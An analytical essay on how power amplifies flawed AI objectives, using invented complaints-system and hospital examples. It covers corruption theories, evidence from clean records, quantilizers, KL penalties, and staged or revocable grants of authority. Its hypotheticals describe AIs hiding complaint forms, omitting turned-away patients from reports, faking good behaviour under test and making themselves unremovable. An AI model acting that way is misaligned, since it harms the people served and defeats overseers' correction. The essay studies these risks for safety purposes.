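Some people hope that many AI systems with different objectives would keep one another in check. The other systems could remove options from an AI or block its choices, but whether this would help people depends on those systems' objectives. An insurer's AI that aimed to cut costs would approve the hospital's new referral rule, because fewer referrals cost less, while an AI working for a patients' group would object. Adding more systems helps only if at least one of them has an objective that counts against the harm and the power to stop it.

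Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that as models get larger, their errors become more alike, which would make them worse at catching one another's mistakes. Capable AIs might also make deals instead of competing, and Yudkowsky thinks a group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably act as one. Carlsmith asks how much better a world of competing staple makers and thumbtack makers would be than a world with only one of them. He thinks agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, but not total control.

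A reader of his essay objected to the assumption that every additional agent with different values makes people worse off. By that reasoning, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, since each newcomer reduces their share of power. Yet few people would expect to be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. Others can create things worth having even if they don't share our values. The reader accepted that the outcome could be very different if the AIs were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

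### From powerful AI to powerless people

Even if AI systems gained a lot of power, people wouldn't necessarily lose theirs. Bales distinguishes *power-to*, the ability to do many things, from *power-over*, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. Someone who cures cancer gains power-to and also gives some to patients. The standard argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power-to, so it can't show by itself that they'll dominate anyone.

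An AI might still seek power over people, to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales argues that the AI would have to be strong enough to control people but not so strong that it had no use for their work and nothing to fear from them, a range of ability he calls the Goldilocks zone. He adds that force would have to work better than trade, although force is risky if people can retaliate, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

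An AI with a goal of unlimited scope could also harm people without controlling anyone, by taking the resources they live on, much as a farmer who clears a forest harms its animals. Bales thinks the case for severe disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems become vastly more capable than people, have goals of unlimited scope and seek power without end. But he considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative and calls the matter unsettled. A hospital's AI could turn patients away even if none of those assumptions were true.

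## Whether this is corruption, and what a good record with little power shows

If the hospital's AI started turning patients away after it gained control of the referral rule, many people would say that power had corrupted it. Whether they are right depends on what corruption means. The question matters in practice because people who think power changes an AI will look for a change in its objective, and in this case the objective stayed the same.

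### Two meanings of corruption

In *Corruption*, Philp (1998) contrasts classical accounts, which link political corruption to a collapse of civic virtue, with modern theories, which focus on the misuse of public office for private gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* describes personal corruption as the spoiling of someone's moral character, as when an honest accountant gives in to pressure from his bosses, starts falsifying the books and gradually loses his disposition to be honest. The entry describes institutional corruption as undermining what an institution does or what it is for.

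If corruption is a change for the worse in the agent, an AI whose objective stays the same hasn't become corrupt, because its fault was there from the start. The encyclopedia's notes to that entry describe a similar case, a vote counter who cheats but was already bad, so cheating doesn't make him worse.

In a looser sense, something can be corrupt without ever having been sound. A faulty copy of a file is corrupt from the start, because people compare it with the original. An objective that came out wrong in training could be corrupt in this sense, but it would already be corrupt before anyone had given the AI much power.

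Theories about the misuse of office differ on how much motive matters. The popular definition, abuse of public power for private gain, seems too narrow even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of police officers who fabricate evidence out of a misplaced sense of justice, and who are corrupt but gain nothing. Emanuela Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti, whose theory the entry describes, say that officials act corruptly when they use their office for an agenda whose rationale doesn't fit their mandate. Motive matters less in Dennis Thompson's theory of institutional corruption, where it is enough that officials work under conditions that tend to create improper influence, "whatever the official's motive". His main example is politicians who do favours for their campaign donors, even if they never intended a trade.

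Thompson's theory is the easiest to extend to an AI, since nobody has to know what the AI was thinking. Seumas Miller's causal theory is the hardest, because Miller holds that only human beings have minds and moral agency. For Miller, damage that nobody could have foreseen or avoided is arguably corrosion rather than corruption. One example is a court system whose judgments get worse over decades because of funding cuts, too gradually for anyone to notice. On this theory, the AI might corrode the hospital's referral process, but any corruption would have to involve people, such as a director who should have foreseen what the AI would do with the rule.

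### Three test cases

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who takes a gold ring from a corpse and finds that turning it makes him invisible. Gyges joins the messengers going to the king's court, where he seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon imagines giving such a ring to a just man and another to an unjust man. He claims that both would end up behaving the same way, since people who act justly do so only because "they have not the power to be unjust", as a student edition of *The Ring of Gyges* translates it.

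If Glaucon is right, the ring doesn't corrupt anyone's character. Gyges would always have taken the kingdom if he could, and the ring made it possible. He still counts as corrupt under the definitions based on office, because he used his position as a messenger against the king he was meant to serve. Of the five premises, the ring mostly affects the last. A thief can steal from a market without the ring, but the ring prevents anyone from stopping him.

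1000-Word Philosophy's *Why be Moral?* (2022) replies to Glaucon that some people would presumably use the ring to do good, like superheroes, since most people care about others to some degree. If so, giving rings to the just man and the unjust man would make them behave less alike, because it would remove the fear of punishment that had made them look similar. Two AI systems with different objectives could likewise behave identically in a job that gives them little power and very differently in one that gives them a lot.

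The student edition also notes that Glaucon seems unaware of how acting for short-term pleasure shapes a person's soul. If he has missed something important, the ring may have only given Gyges new options at first, and acting on them may then have made him a much worse man as king than he had been as a shepherd.

The second case is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Cotra describes him as a committed "double-or-nothing" utilitarian before and after he made his billions, and she bets that losing them hasn't changed him either. If so, power didn't corrupt his character. A jury convicted him in 2023 of defrauding FTX's customers, so he fits the definitions based on the misuse of a position. Cotra thinks only some connotations of "corrupt" suit him. She thinks it's fair to call his willingness to lie and cheat corrupt, but believes much of the danger came from an ideology he sincerely held.

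An ideology like this can become more dangerous without changing. Suppose a gambler has a 51 percent chance of doubling his money and a 49 percent chance of losing it all. Each bet raises his expected wealth by 2 percent, so someone who cares only about the expected total will keep betting. After ten bets, his expected wealth is 22 percent higher, but his chance of having anything left is about 0.1 percent. If he bets his own $100, hardly anyone will care. If he controls other people's savings, the same attitude will almost certainly ruin them. This example is an illustration, not a description of FTX's trades. Cotra's claim about Bankman-Fried is only an opinion, since she doesn't compare his conduct before and after he became rich.

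The third case is the complaints system from the first section. It aimed to keep complaints closed, and it hid the complaint form once it controlled the website. Nothing inside it changed, so power didn't corrupt its character, if it has one.

Whether the system misused its position depends on its mandate. If the mandate was to meet the written target, the system did what the company told it to do, but if it was to solve customers' problems, hiding the form was a clear misuse. The second reading is closer to how companies treat human managers, who couldn't excuse hiding the form by pointing to the target. So it makes sense to say the system used its power corruptly, as long as nobody concludes that the power changed it.

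### Whether the AI was already defective

It might seem unfair to call the complaints system defective in its first job, when it had never done anything wrong. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) raises the same problem about people, who can't control the situations they face. A man who became an officer in a concentration camp might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Another man, who lived quietly in Argentina, might have become such an officer if he hadn't left Germany on business in 1930. Nagel writes that we judge people for what they actually do, so these two men have different moral records even if they would have acted the same way in the same circumstances.

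Nagel also thinks that people can have vices they never act on. An envious person who warmly congratulates a rival is still envious. By analogy, the complaints system could have had a bad disposition despite its spotless record.

Some philosophers try to remove luck from these judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), Norvin Richards argues that people deserve to be judged for what they would have done, and that their actions matter as evidence of this. Michael Zimmerman goes further and holds that the man in Argentina is responsible to the same degree as the camp officer, though not for any particular act.

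Nathan Hanna objects with two examples. Jimmy has promised his spouse to stop eating at McDonald's, and he avoids driving past one because he would give in. He is surely less to blame than if he had driven past and broken his promise. Jenny grew up in a peaceful utopia and never developed the traits needed to resist tyranny, so she would collaborate with a regime like the Nazis' if she lived under one. Hanna thinks she is less to blame than someone who actually collaborated.

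The complaints system would be like Jimmy if it had predicted that it would hide the form and had asked the company not to give it control of the website. Its disposition would be the same, but it would be much safer. A system whose training never included decisions about websites is more like Jenny. It may behave badly there because its developers never had a chance to correct that behaviour.

However, a company deciding whether to promote an AI needs to know only whether it would do harm in the new job, not whether it deserves blame. Nagel himself distinguishes judging that someone is bad from judging that it's a bad thing that he exists. Whether the AI would do harm in the new job is also a separate question from whether it would do harm in the old one. A rope that can hold 50 kilograms is strong enough for a washing line, but the same rope would be dangerously weak as a lift cable.

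The complaints system's preference for closed complaints over solved problems also existed before the company promoted the system, so power didn't create it. If the company always meant to give the system control of the website, it built a defective system, but if it built the system only to write replies, the mistake was promoting it.

Critics of Zimmerman doubt that there is always a fact about what a person would have done in another situation. That doubt is weaker for software, because a company can copy its AI and put the copy in a different job, which nobody can do with the man who left Germany for Argentina.

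### Taking the power away

One way to test whether power changed an agent is to take the power away. If the agent goes back to behaving as it did before, the wider options that power gave it are enough to explain why it behaved worse. If it still behaves badly, its values or beliefs probably changed while it had power.

The comparison has to involve choices the agent could make both with and without the extra power. If a company demotes its corrupt head of procurement to clerk, he'll stop taking bribes because nobody will offer him any, which reveals little about his values. Checking whether he now pads his expenses, which he could always have done, would reveal more. Similarly, the company could take the website away from the complaints system and have it answer the same 1,000 complaints it answered before. If 20 of its original replies were misleading and 22 of the new ones are, there is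 no sign of a change, but if 90 of the new ones are, something in the system is different.

If an AI has fixed weights and no memory, it will behave as it did before when returned to the same position, apart from random variation. The test is worth running on an AI that learns from its work or keeps notes, or that its developers have retrained. The company doesn't have to wait until it wants the power back. It can run one copy with the website and another without it at the same time, so that changes in customers over time can't explain a difference between them.

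Some historical cases roughly allow this comparison. Leopold II was a constitutional monarch in Belgium and, from 1885 to 1908, the absolute ruler of the Congo Free State, where forced labour and violence under his regime killed enormous numbers of people. Because he ruled both countries in the same years, a change in his character can't explain why he treated them so differently. In the Congo, he faced none of the limits that the Belgian parliament and constitution placed on him at home. But he may also have cared less about the Congolese than about Belgians, so the difference in his treatment of them can't be attributed only to the difference in his power.

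The test can fail because nobody can take the power back. Gyges killed the only person who could have dismissed him, and a powerful AI might give itself access that its developers don't know about. It can also fail because the effects of the AI's conduct may remain after developers remove its access. Customers who gave up on the hidden form may never complain again, so the system would return to an easier job than it had before.

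Bad conduct after a demotion doesn't prove that a system's values changed, because the system may have learned something while it had more power. Suppose that while running the website, the complaints system discovers that most customers give up when it asks them for a fourth document. Back in its old job, it starts asking for a fourth document in its replies. Its objective is the same, and it could have done this before its promotion, but it hadn't thought of it. The company could delete the notes the system made while running the website and test it again. If the system then behaved as it used to, the company would still have to read the deleted notes, because they might contain new goals as well as new tricks.

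Good conduct after a demotion can be misleading too. An official may behave well because he wants his job back, or because people now watch him closely. With language models, as in the experiment with kings and bosses, the title itself might cause the bad behaviour. Taking away the title and the power together wouldn't show which had mattered.

### The claim that secure power improves people

Some people who write about AI believe that power would make most people better if it were secure enough. In their view, history is a poor guide because no ruler has ever been really secure. Rulers who lost power often lost their lives. Rulers also needed other people's labour and money, which they often took by force, and their advisers had good reasons to flatter them.

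A ruler with an obedient and vastly capable AI would have much less to fear and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. The ruler could also get honest advice from the AI and would have plenty of time to consider it. Supporters of this argument think most such rulers would treat people well and gradually become wiser, because most people wish others more good than harm. They accept that a truly cruel person with this much power would be a disaster.

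One reply is that security also removes reasons to behave well. Rulers have usually needed some loyalty and work from their subjects, so they couldn't ignore them completely. Comfort also doesn't reliably make people examine themselves. A ruler could ask the AI for honest criticism but could just as easily ask for praise or entertainment, and nothing would force the ruler to choose between them. A ruler who sincerely held a harmful ideology could impose it on everyone.

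The experiments on human power don't settle the dispute, because none of them gave anyone complete and permanent security. The optimistic view relies heavily on rulers choosing to listen to criticism, and security makes it easier for them to ignore it.

Most of the argument doesn't apply to an AI with a fixed objective, because learning more about the world won't improve its objective. The part about fear applies to some extent, since an AI that harms people only to stop them from switching it off has less reason to harm them once they can't. But this would remove only one motive for harm, and if the AI had others, people could no longer switch it off.

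The point about wealth applies if the AI's objective gives people's welfare at least some weight. Suppose the AI counts one unit of benefit to people as w units of its own goal. It will help them whenever

w · b > c

where b is the benefit to people and c is how much of its own goal the AI gives up. If w is 0.001 and c is 1, the AI helps only when the benefit is greater than 1,000. If the AI becomes so rich that the same help costs it only 0.001, it helps whenever the benefit is greater than 1. If w is 0, it never gives anything up for people, however rich it becomes. The complaints system gives no weight to customers' welfare, so security wouldn't make it bring back the form. It would have no need to hide the form if it were powerful enough to keep every complaint closed by solving the problem, but even then it would have no reason to prefer the honest method.

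### What a thousand clean decisions show

Suppose that before its promotion, the complaints system answers 1,000 complaints without a single bad reply. If each reply independently had a chance p of being bad, the chance of getting no bad replies would be

(1 − p)^1000

This equals 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent, so the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below that level. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean decisions, so 10,000 clean decisions would lower it to about 0.03 percent. Even at a failure rate of 0.3 percent, a system that answered a million complaints would write 3,000 bad replies.

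The calculation also requires the cases to be independent. If all 1,000 complaints belong to 20 types, and the system handles every complaint of a given type the same way, the company has seen only 20 independent cases. The limit is then about 14 percent.

More importantly, the limit applies only to replies. The system could not hide the form in its first job, so even a record of a million clean replies would include no case where it could have hidden the form and didn't.

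A good record can still be indirect evidence about the system's objective, depending on how a wrong objective would show up in the first job. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the system aims to close complaints rather than solve problems. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a system with the right objective never writes a bad reply.

| Chance of a bad reply to each complaint if the objective is wrong | Chance that the objective is wrong after 1,000 clean replies |
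|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 0.0005% |

A record of 1,000 clean replies is good evidence against the wrong objective if that objective would have caused occasional bad ones. If it would have caused none, the company has learned nothing about the objective, however long the record. In the original example, helping customers was nearly the only way to keep a complaint closed, so the company would be close to the first row. Richards's argument about people has the same implication. Actions may be the best evidence of what someone would do, but the man in Argentina never faced the situation in which we could have seen what he would do.

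None of this involves deception. A separate worry is that an AI system might recognize that it is being tested and behave well until it has enough power to do what it wants. Its record could look exactly like that of the complaints system. But the complaints system would behave the same way whether or not anyone was watching. It has no secret plan to hide the form, just as Gyges, who was astonished when he first became invisible, had not been waiting for that power.

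Unlike an AI that is only imperfect, a deceptive AI has a reason to behave better in a test than in the real job. A realistic test of the new job or a direct question would therefore be much more informative about the complaints system than about a deceptive one. If the company asked the complaints system to list every way of keeping complaints closed, the system might well mention hiding the form. But the company can't tell from the clean record which kind of system it has.

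### Evidence that can carry over to a more powerful job

The company could increase the system's power in stages and check the results each time. Whether success at one stage is evidence about the next depends on what each stage adds. If the system gets control of the website's colours, then its layout and finally its forms, how it handles the colours is no evidence of what it will do with the forms. The hospital had this problem, because how the AI moved staff was no evidence of what it would do with the referral rule.

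The company would learn more by giving the system control of the whole website for 2 percent of customers. The harmful option would be available from the start, while the system could still do little damage. Adding customers later would increase the scale but allow few new kinds of action. This approach doesn't work for harms that appear only at a large scale, such as the fund whose purchases moved the market price, or for harms that take years to show.

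A simulation avoids the risk to real customers. The company could give a copy of the system a copy of the website, with simulated customers who complain, search for the form and sometimes give up. This comes close to the experiment that philosophers can only imagine for the man in Argentina. The simulation's value depends on how realistic the customers are and whether it includes the harmful options. The testers also have to measure whether the customers' problems get solved, because hiding the form would look like a success if they measured closed complaints.

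Simulations can also miss rare behaviour. If the system thinks of hiding the form in one run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about 90 percent of the time. Over a million runs in the real job, the system would think of it about 100 times.

The company can also examine the objective directly by comparing it with what the company wants. Checking whether the objective changed after the promotion wouldn't reveal the problem, because it didn't change. The comparison is easiest if somebody wrote the objective down. An objective that formed in training has no text to read, and looking inside the network gives only partial evidence of what the objective is. Even a complete description would have to be compared with wishes that the company may never have written down.

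A difference between the two establishes only the first premise of the argument. To find out whether the difference matters, someone has to ask which actions in the new job would raise the score without helping customers. For the complaints system, an employee could do this in an afternoon, without giving the system any new power. If the employee thought of hiding the form, the company could make sure the simulation allowed it and that the trial with 2 percent of customers would detect it.

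## How much power to give an imperfect objective

Once the company knows that its complaints system would hide the form, it can do more than grant or refuse the system control of the website. It can remove the harmful option, make the system pursue its score less aggressively, or give the system a better objective. Each remedy has drawbacks, and they fail in different circumstances.

### Fewer options

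Economists study this choice as delegation. In the problem Bengt Holmström began to analyse in the 1970s, a principal (the person in charge) lets an agent decide because the agent knows more, even though the agent wants something slightly different. The principal can't pay the agent for good decisions and can only choose which actions to allow.

Suppose a hospital's AI decides how much to spend on extra staff each month. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 (in millions of dollars), and only the AI knows what it is. The AI always wants to spend b more than that. The loss to the hospital is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the right amount. If the hospital caps spending at c, where c is at least b, the expected loss is

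b²(c − b) + (b³ + (1 − c)³)/3

This is smallest when c = 1 − b, where it equals b² − 4b³/3.

| The AI's bias, b | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss with no cap | Loss if the hospital always spends 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.0625 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.1, the AI's knowledge helps the hospital far more than its bias hurts, so the hospital should let it decide almost everything. With a bias of 0.5, the AI's preferred spending is at least 0.5 every month, so it always spends up to the cap. Its knowledge then makes no difference, and the hospital might as well set the amount itself.

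Even when the hospital sets the cap perfectly, the cap makes the AI spend too little in some months. With a bias of 0.1, the right amount is above the cap in one month out of ten, and the AI can't spend that much even though it has the information to choose a better amount.

A cap reduces the loss by only 13 percent in the first row because the bias is constant, so this AI never misses the right amount by more than 0.1, however large its budget. A cap matters more when the objective fails at the extremes. If the true benefit is x − x²/20, as in the earlier formula, the best cap is 10, which gives a benefit of 5. A cap of 5 lowers that benefit by 1.25, and forbidding the AI to act lowers it by 5. Letting the AI reach 40 lowers it by 45. People who suspect this kind of error should therefore prefer a cap that is too low to one that is too high.

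It can even make sense to forbid an option that does some good. The economists Mark Armstrong and John Vickers studied a principal who can inspect the project an agent proposes but doesn't know what other projects the agent could have proposed. Suppose an AI can always find a mediocre plan worth 1 to patients, and half the time it can also find a good plan worth 6. If its objective favours the mediocre plan, it will always propose that plan. If the hospital bans mediocre plans, it gets the good plan half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3 instead of 1. The ban is a mistake if the good plan is available less than one time in six.

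All these calculations assume that the AI can't get around the limit.

### Less pressure

The hospital could also leave the AI's options alone and have it choose less aggressively. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a design for this called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as the chance that a human manager would take it. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random according to the base probabilities.

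A quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's, even for kinds of harm nobody anticipated. According to MIRI, no other method with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected score. If the base distribution has an expected harm of 0.001, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected harm of at most 0.1. If a harm of 1 means a catastrophe, that limit still allows a one in ten chance of one, so the base distribution has to be very safe already.

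In an invented example, human managers are equally likely to draw up any of 1,000 plans for cutting waiting times. One plan tightens the referral rule, which gives the shortest wait but has a benefit to patients of −12. The other 999 have benefits spread evenly from 0 to 6, and among these, plans with greater benefits also have shorter waits.

| The AI picks at random from | Chance of tightening the rule | Average benefit to patients |
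|---|---|---|
| All the plans | 0.1% | 3.0 |
| The top half | 0.2% | 4.5 |
| The top tenth | 1% | 5.5 |
| The top hundredth | 10% | 4.2 |
| Only the top plan | 100% | −12 |

Choosing from the top tenth works well here because the worst plan is only moderately bad. If tightening the rule made patients 1,200 units worse off, choosing from the top tenth would leave them about 6 units worse off on average, while choosing from the top half would leave them 2 units better off. The hospital therefore needs some idea of how bad the worst plan could be to choose q well.

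An AI that settles for a good enough result might still build a second AI that maximises, since that is an effective way to get a good result. A quantilizer based on the behaviour of human managers would rarely do this if those managers almost never would. But it would also rarely choose excellent plans that are unusual, so MIRI warns that a quantilizer reduces the benefits of a very capable AI as well as the risks.

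Quantilizers also do badly when they make many decisions. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer can make a harmful action ten times as likely in a single decision. If the harm requires a particular action in each of six separate decisions, the combination can become a million times as likely. The AI could instead rank whole sequences of six decisions and choose from the top tenth. This would keep the factor at ten, but the AI would select much less strongly at each step.

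### When a quantilizer is the right choice

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when this method gives a better guarantee than either copying people or maximising the score. He splits an action's true value into the score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. He assumes that people's own actions have a hidden loss of at most k on average. If the hidden part can be a loss but never a gain, a quantilizer's average true value is at least

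average score − k/q

With k = 0.05 and q = 0.1, the outcome for people is at most 0.5 worse than the score indicates. Under these assumptions, no strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer with a suitable q.

If hidden gains can be arbitrarily large, the guarantee disappears. Suppose 99 out of 100 ordinary actions have a hidden loss of 1,000, and one has a hidden gain of 99,000. The average is zero, so people's behaviour looks harmless overall. But a quantilizer that leaves out the one good action causes a hidden loss of 1,000 every time. Carey proves that if hidden losses and gains are both unlimited, only copying people gives any guarantee. If losses have a limit but gains don't, either copying or maximising gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

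The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* argues that a fully autonomous AI with a general task could do enormous good or harm through distant consequences, so copying people is the only approach that is safe in theory. An AI that did this might think faster than people, but not better. For narrower tasks, a quantilizer might be suitable if a modest improvement on human performance is enough, and if people have expressed everything important either in the score or in how they act. The quantilizer must also not make rare, very large benefits less common. The post leaves open whether any important task meets these conditions.

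Carey also ran experiments on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. In one, a car had to climb a hill to a finishing line, but its score depended on how far right it was. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its score depended on how far it leaned. In the third, a pinball player could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely, which the designer didn't want. Agents trained to maximise the scores exploited all three flaws. The quantilizers, which learned from the highest-scoring examples of people playing, did better on the true measure in every task.

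Quantilizers were less successful against agents that simply copied all the human examples than against maximisers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than copying in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theory provided a guarantee. Carey's abstract describes quantilization as outperforming the baselines on these tasks, but it consistently outperformed only the maximisers. The results support using less optimization pressure than a maximiser does, but they don't establish that some selection is reliably better than none.

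### Penalties for departing from ordinary behaviour

Developers of language models already use a related method. They train the model to get a high score from a reward model, but subtract a penalty for departing from a base model. If U is the score, the training objective is

average of U − β · KL

where KL is the divergence from the base model and β sets the size of the penalty. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(U/β). When β is 1, an answer that scores 2 points more than another becomes about 7 times as likely relative to it. When β is 0.5, the factor is about 55.

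Kwa and colleagues show that the tails of the reward model's errors matter here too. The penalty can work well if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get a very high average score while barely departing from the base model and without giving people any more of what they want.

Suppose the base model's answer has a 1/x² chance of scoring above x, and high scores are almost entirely due to error. About one in a million of its answers then scores above 1,000. If training raises this to one in a hundred and leaves the other answers in their old proportions, the average score rises by about 20. The KL divergence from the base model is only 0.08 nats, less than half that produced by choosing the better of two answers. Raising the share of answers that score above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 gives the same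 increase with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. If true value has light tails, its average hardly changes in either case, because the trained model is still so close to the base model.

The penalty fails here because it limits how far the model departs from the base on average, not how much more likely it can make any single answer. In the example, training made the extreme answers 10,000 times as likely, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could have made them at most 100 times as likely.

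Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training may not end this way, because a model with a high score and a tiny divergence is only one of many that do well on the training objective. They think it more likely that both the score and the divergence will keep growing, which could still raise true value. They worry more about what happens when developers hold the divergence fixed. A model could then raise its score by making its rare, extreme answers more extreme while the quality of the rest declines. They consider this likely but haven't proved it.

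They also found little sign of the problem in the reward model they searched for extreme scores. If a language model gave the highest-scoring text they found 1 percent of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02. Its divergence would be about 13 nats, similar to that from choosing the best of 1.7 million ordinary answers.

Capping the reward would prevent the problem but can create another. A trading system with capped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one, so it would have no incentive to avoid the worse outcome. Financial returns have heavy tails, so an objective that ignores the extremes leaves out much of what the owner cares about.

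### Goldilocks' Law

If too much optimization pressure does harm and zero pressure achieves nothing, some level in between might be better than both. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. As with language models, their AI maximises its score minus a penalty for departing from a base policy, but they multiply the score by a number λ, which measures the optimization pressure. The base policy picks at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or about what people want.

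However few bits of information the designer can provide, there is provably a proxy within that limit and a positive λ for which the AI does better than the contemporary value, the best that any uninformed policy can do on average. The proof requires only that some policies in the base sometimes turn out better than others.

The theorem applies to *some* proxy, not every proxy. If a hospital's objective ranked all plans in the wrong order, patients would do best with no optimization pressure. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the gain is, which might be tiny, and it gives no method for finding the right λ. Marklund and colleagues say in their abstract that the right constraints yield "valuable outcomes", but they prove only that the average outcome can be better than the baseline.

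The table of 1,000 plans shows that the top tenth is about right, but only because it includes the benefit to patients. A real hospital would have to raise the optimization pressure in small steps and measure patients' health separately, much as doctors look for the highest safe dose of a drug.

Marklund and colleagues interpret both this kind of penalty and stopping training early as limiting how much the AI learns about its environment. Both therefore also limit what the AI can achieve, and reducing the risk without that limitation remains an open problem.

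### Updating the objective

If people can correct an objective as they go, it doesn't have to be right for every situation from the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add such corrections to their model of an AI that moves resources between the things people care about. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and gives the AI a new proxy objective, keeps the old one, or switches the AI off.

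Without further assumptions, this doesn't help. In the worst case, the AI could gain a hundredth of a unit of revenue by destroying a hundred units of content diversity before anyone could react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI is efficient, meaning that it reduces one thing only as much as needed to increase another. They then prove that the person can guarantee an improvement by always having the AI pursue whatever is most valuable at the time relative to the resources it uses.

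In their website example, revenue and engagement quality (A and B) start at 1, and diversity and well-being (C and D) start at 7. At that point, one unit of the budget adds about 0.5 to the benefit if the system spends it on A or B, but only 0.07 if it spends it on C or D, so the designer has the system pursue A + B. When all four reach 5, the benefit is at its maximum of 20 and every use of the budget is equally valuable, so the designer stops the system.

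The result depends on how often the designer checks. If A and B reach 6 before the next check, the benefit is still 19.5, and the designer can restore it to 20 by having the system pursue C + D. If nobody checks until the system has finished, the benefit falls to 14.1, as it did with a fixed objective. The designer can reverse this too in the model, but users who have left a real website may not return. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the requirement as a limit on how quickly the AI changes the world, so that people have time to react.

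The designer can also combine changing the objective with a ban on side effects. Holding C and D fixed prevented any improvement earlier, but suppose the system instead pursues A + C while holding B and D fixed. Both A and C move to 5. The system then pursues B + D while holding A and C fixed, and the benefit reaches 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating such steps leads to the best possible state, though they acknowledge that keeping everything else constant is hard in practice.

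At every check, the designer in this model has to know how much a little more of each thing is worth. This is difficult because well-being is extremely hard to measure. But it is easier than writing down in advance what every possible combination is worth, because the designer only has to judge the current situation.

In the toy case behind Marklund and colleagues' first theorem, the designer needed at least 2.3 million bits to cover a million boxes of outcomes. If the AI first found out which box it had and then asked about the outcomes in it, the minimum would fall to about 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues recommend letting the AI ask questions and learn from feedback, but they leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

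An AI can get more useful feedback by starting with small changes. When a hospital shortens waits by working better, other figures, such as the number of patients treated and the number who return with complications, usually improve or stay the same. Tightening the hospital's referral rule would also shorten waits, but fewer patients would be treated. An AI that kept these other figures near their usual range would stop and ask before making such a change. People could then tell it which figures it may safely alter, and it could gradually make larger changes.

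A drawback of this caution is that the AI would also preserve usual figures that reflect faults in the hospital, such as long hours for nurses, until somebody told it not to.

### When the AI can influence the feedback

Updating works only if the AI doesn't interfere with it, a condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call key to their solution. An AI with enough power may have a reason to interfere. Suppose the hospital's AI has cut the average wait from 24 days to 6 by tightening the referral rule. If the director learned how many patients the rule turned away, she would add them to the objective, and the wait would return to 24 days, which is 18 days worse by the AI's present objective. If the AI also writes the director's monthly report, it would do better on that objective by leaving those patients out.

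Making the director's approval the objective doesn't solve this. If a plan with a benefit of 7 gets an approval score of 7, and a plan with a benefit of 3 gets a 9 because the AI can describe it attractively, the AI will choose the second plan. Even without intending to deceive her, an AI that drafts 100 explanations of a plan and submits the one most likely to win approval will tend to select whatever persuades her, including mistakes she is unlikely to notice.

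A better objective therefore depends on limiting the AI's options in at least one way, which is to keep the feedback out of its control. Someone else at the hospital could phone a random sample of all the patients whose doctors tried to refer them. If the rule turned away 5 percent of these patients, a sample of 60 would include at least one of those turned away 95 percent of the time. The sample has to come from the doctors' records because the AI's waiting list would omit the patients who were turned away.

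### Granting power in stages

In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. In it, Anthropic says it expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in their values and behaviour grows. It considers giving them irrevocable, high-stakes power a much larger step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid that step for now wherever possible. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct or shut down AI systems, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning.

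How much trust is enough to give an AI more power depends heavily on whether that power can be revoked. Suppose the hospital's AI now provides a benefit of 6 a year by moving staff. New authority would raise this to 9 a year if the AI's objective is good enough for the job, and lower it to −12 a year if it isn't. The hospital plans for ten years, so keeping the current arrangement is worth 60.

If the hospital can take the authority back after one bad year, it loses 12 in that year and then gets 6 in each of the other nine, for a total of 42. Let p be the chance that the objective is good enough. Granting the authority is worthwhile if

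90p + 42(1 − p) > 60

which is true when p is above 37.5 percent. If the grant is irrevocable, a bad objective costs 120 over the ten years, and the condition becomes

90p − 120(1 − p) > 60

The hospital then has to be more than 86 percent sure. This assumes that the hospital notices the harm within a year and that the AI hasn't made itself impossible to remove. If either assumption is wrong, the hospital should treat the grant as irrevocable, even if the contract allows the hospital to revoke it.

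### The price of restraint

A hospital that refuses to give the AI new authority loses 3 units of benefit every year if the objective was good enough after all. Supervision also slows the AI down. If it can make a change in an hour that takes the director a week to assess, waiting for her each time means working at less than 1 percent of its possible speed. Anthropic's constitution accepts losses of this kind. It acknowledges that an AI that never resists correction won't do so even when resisting would be right, and that the resulting losses might not be small.

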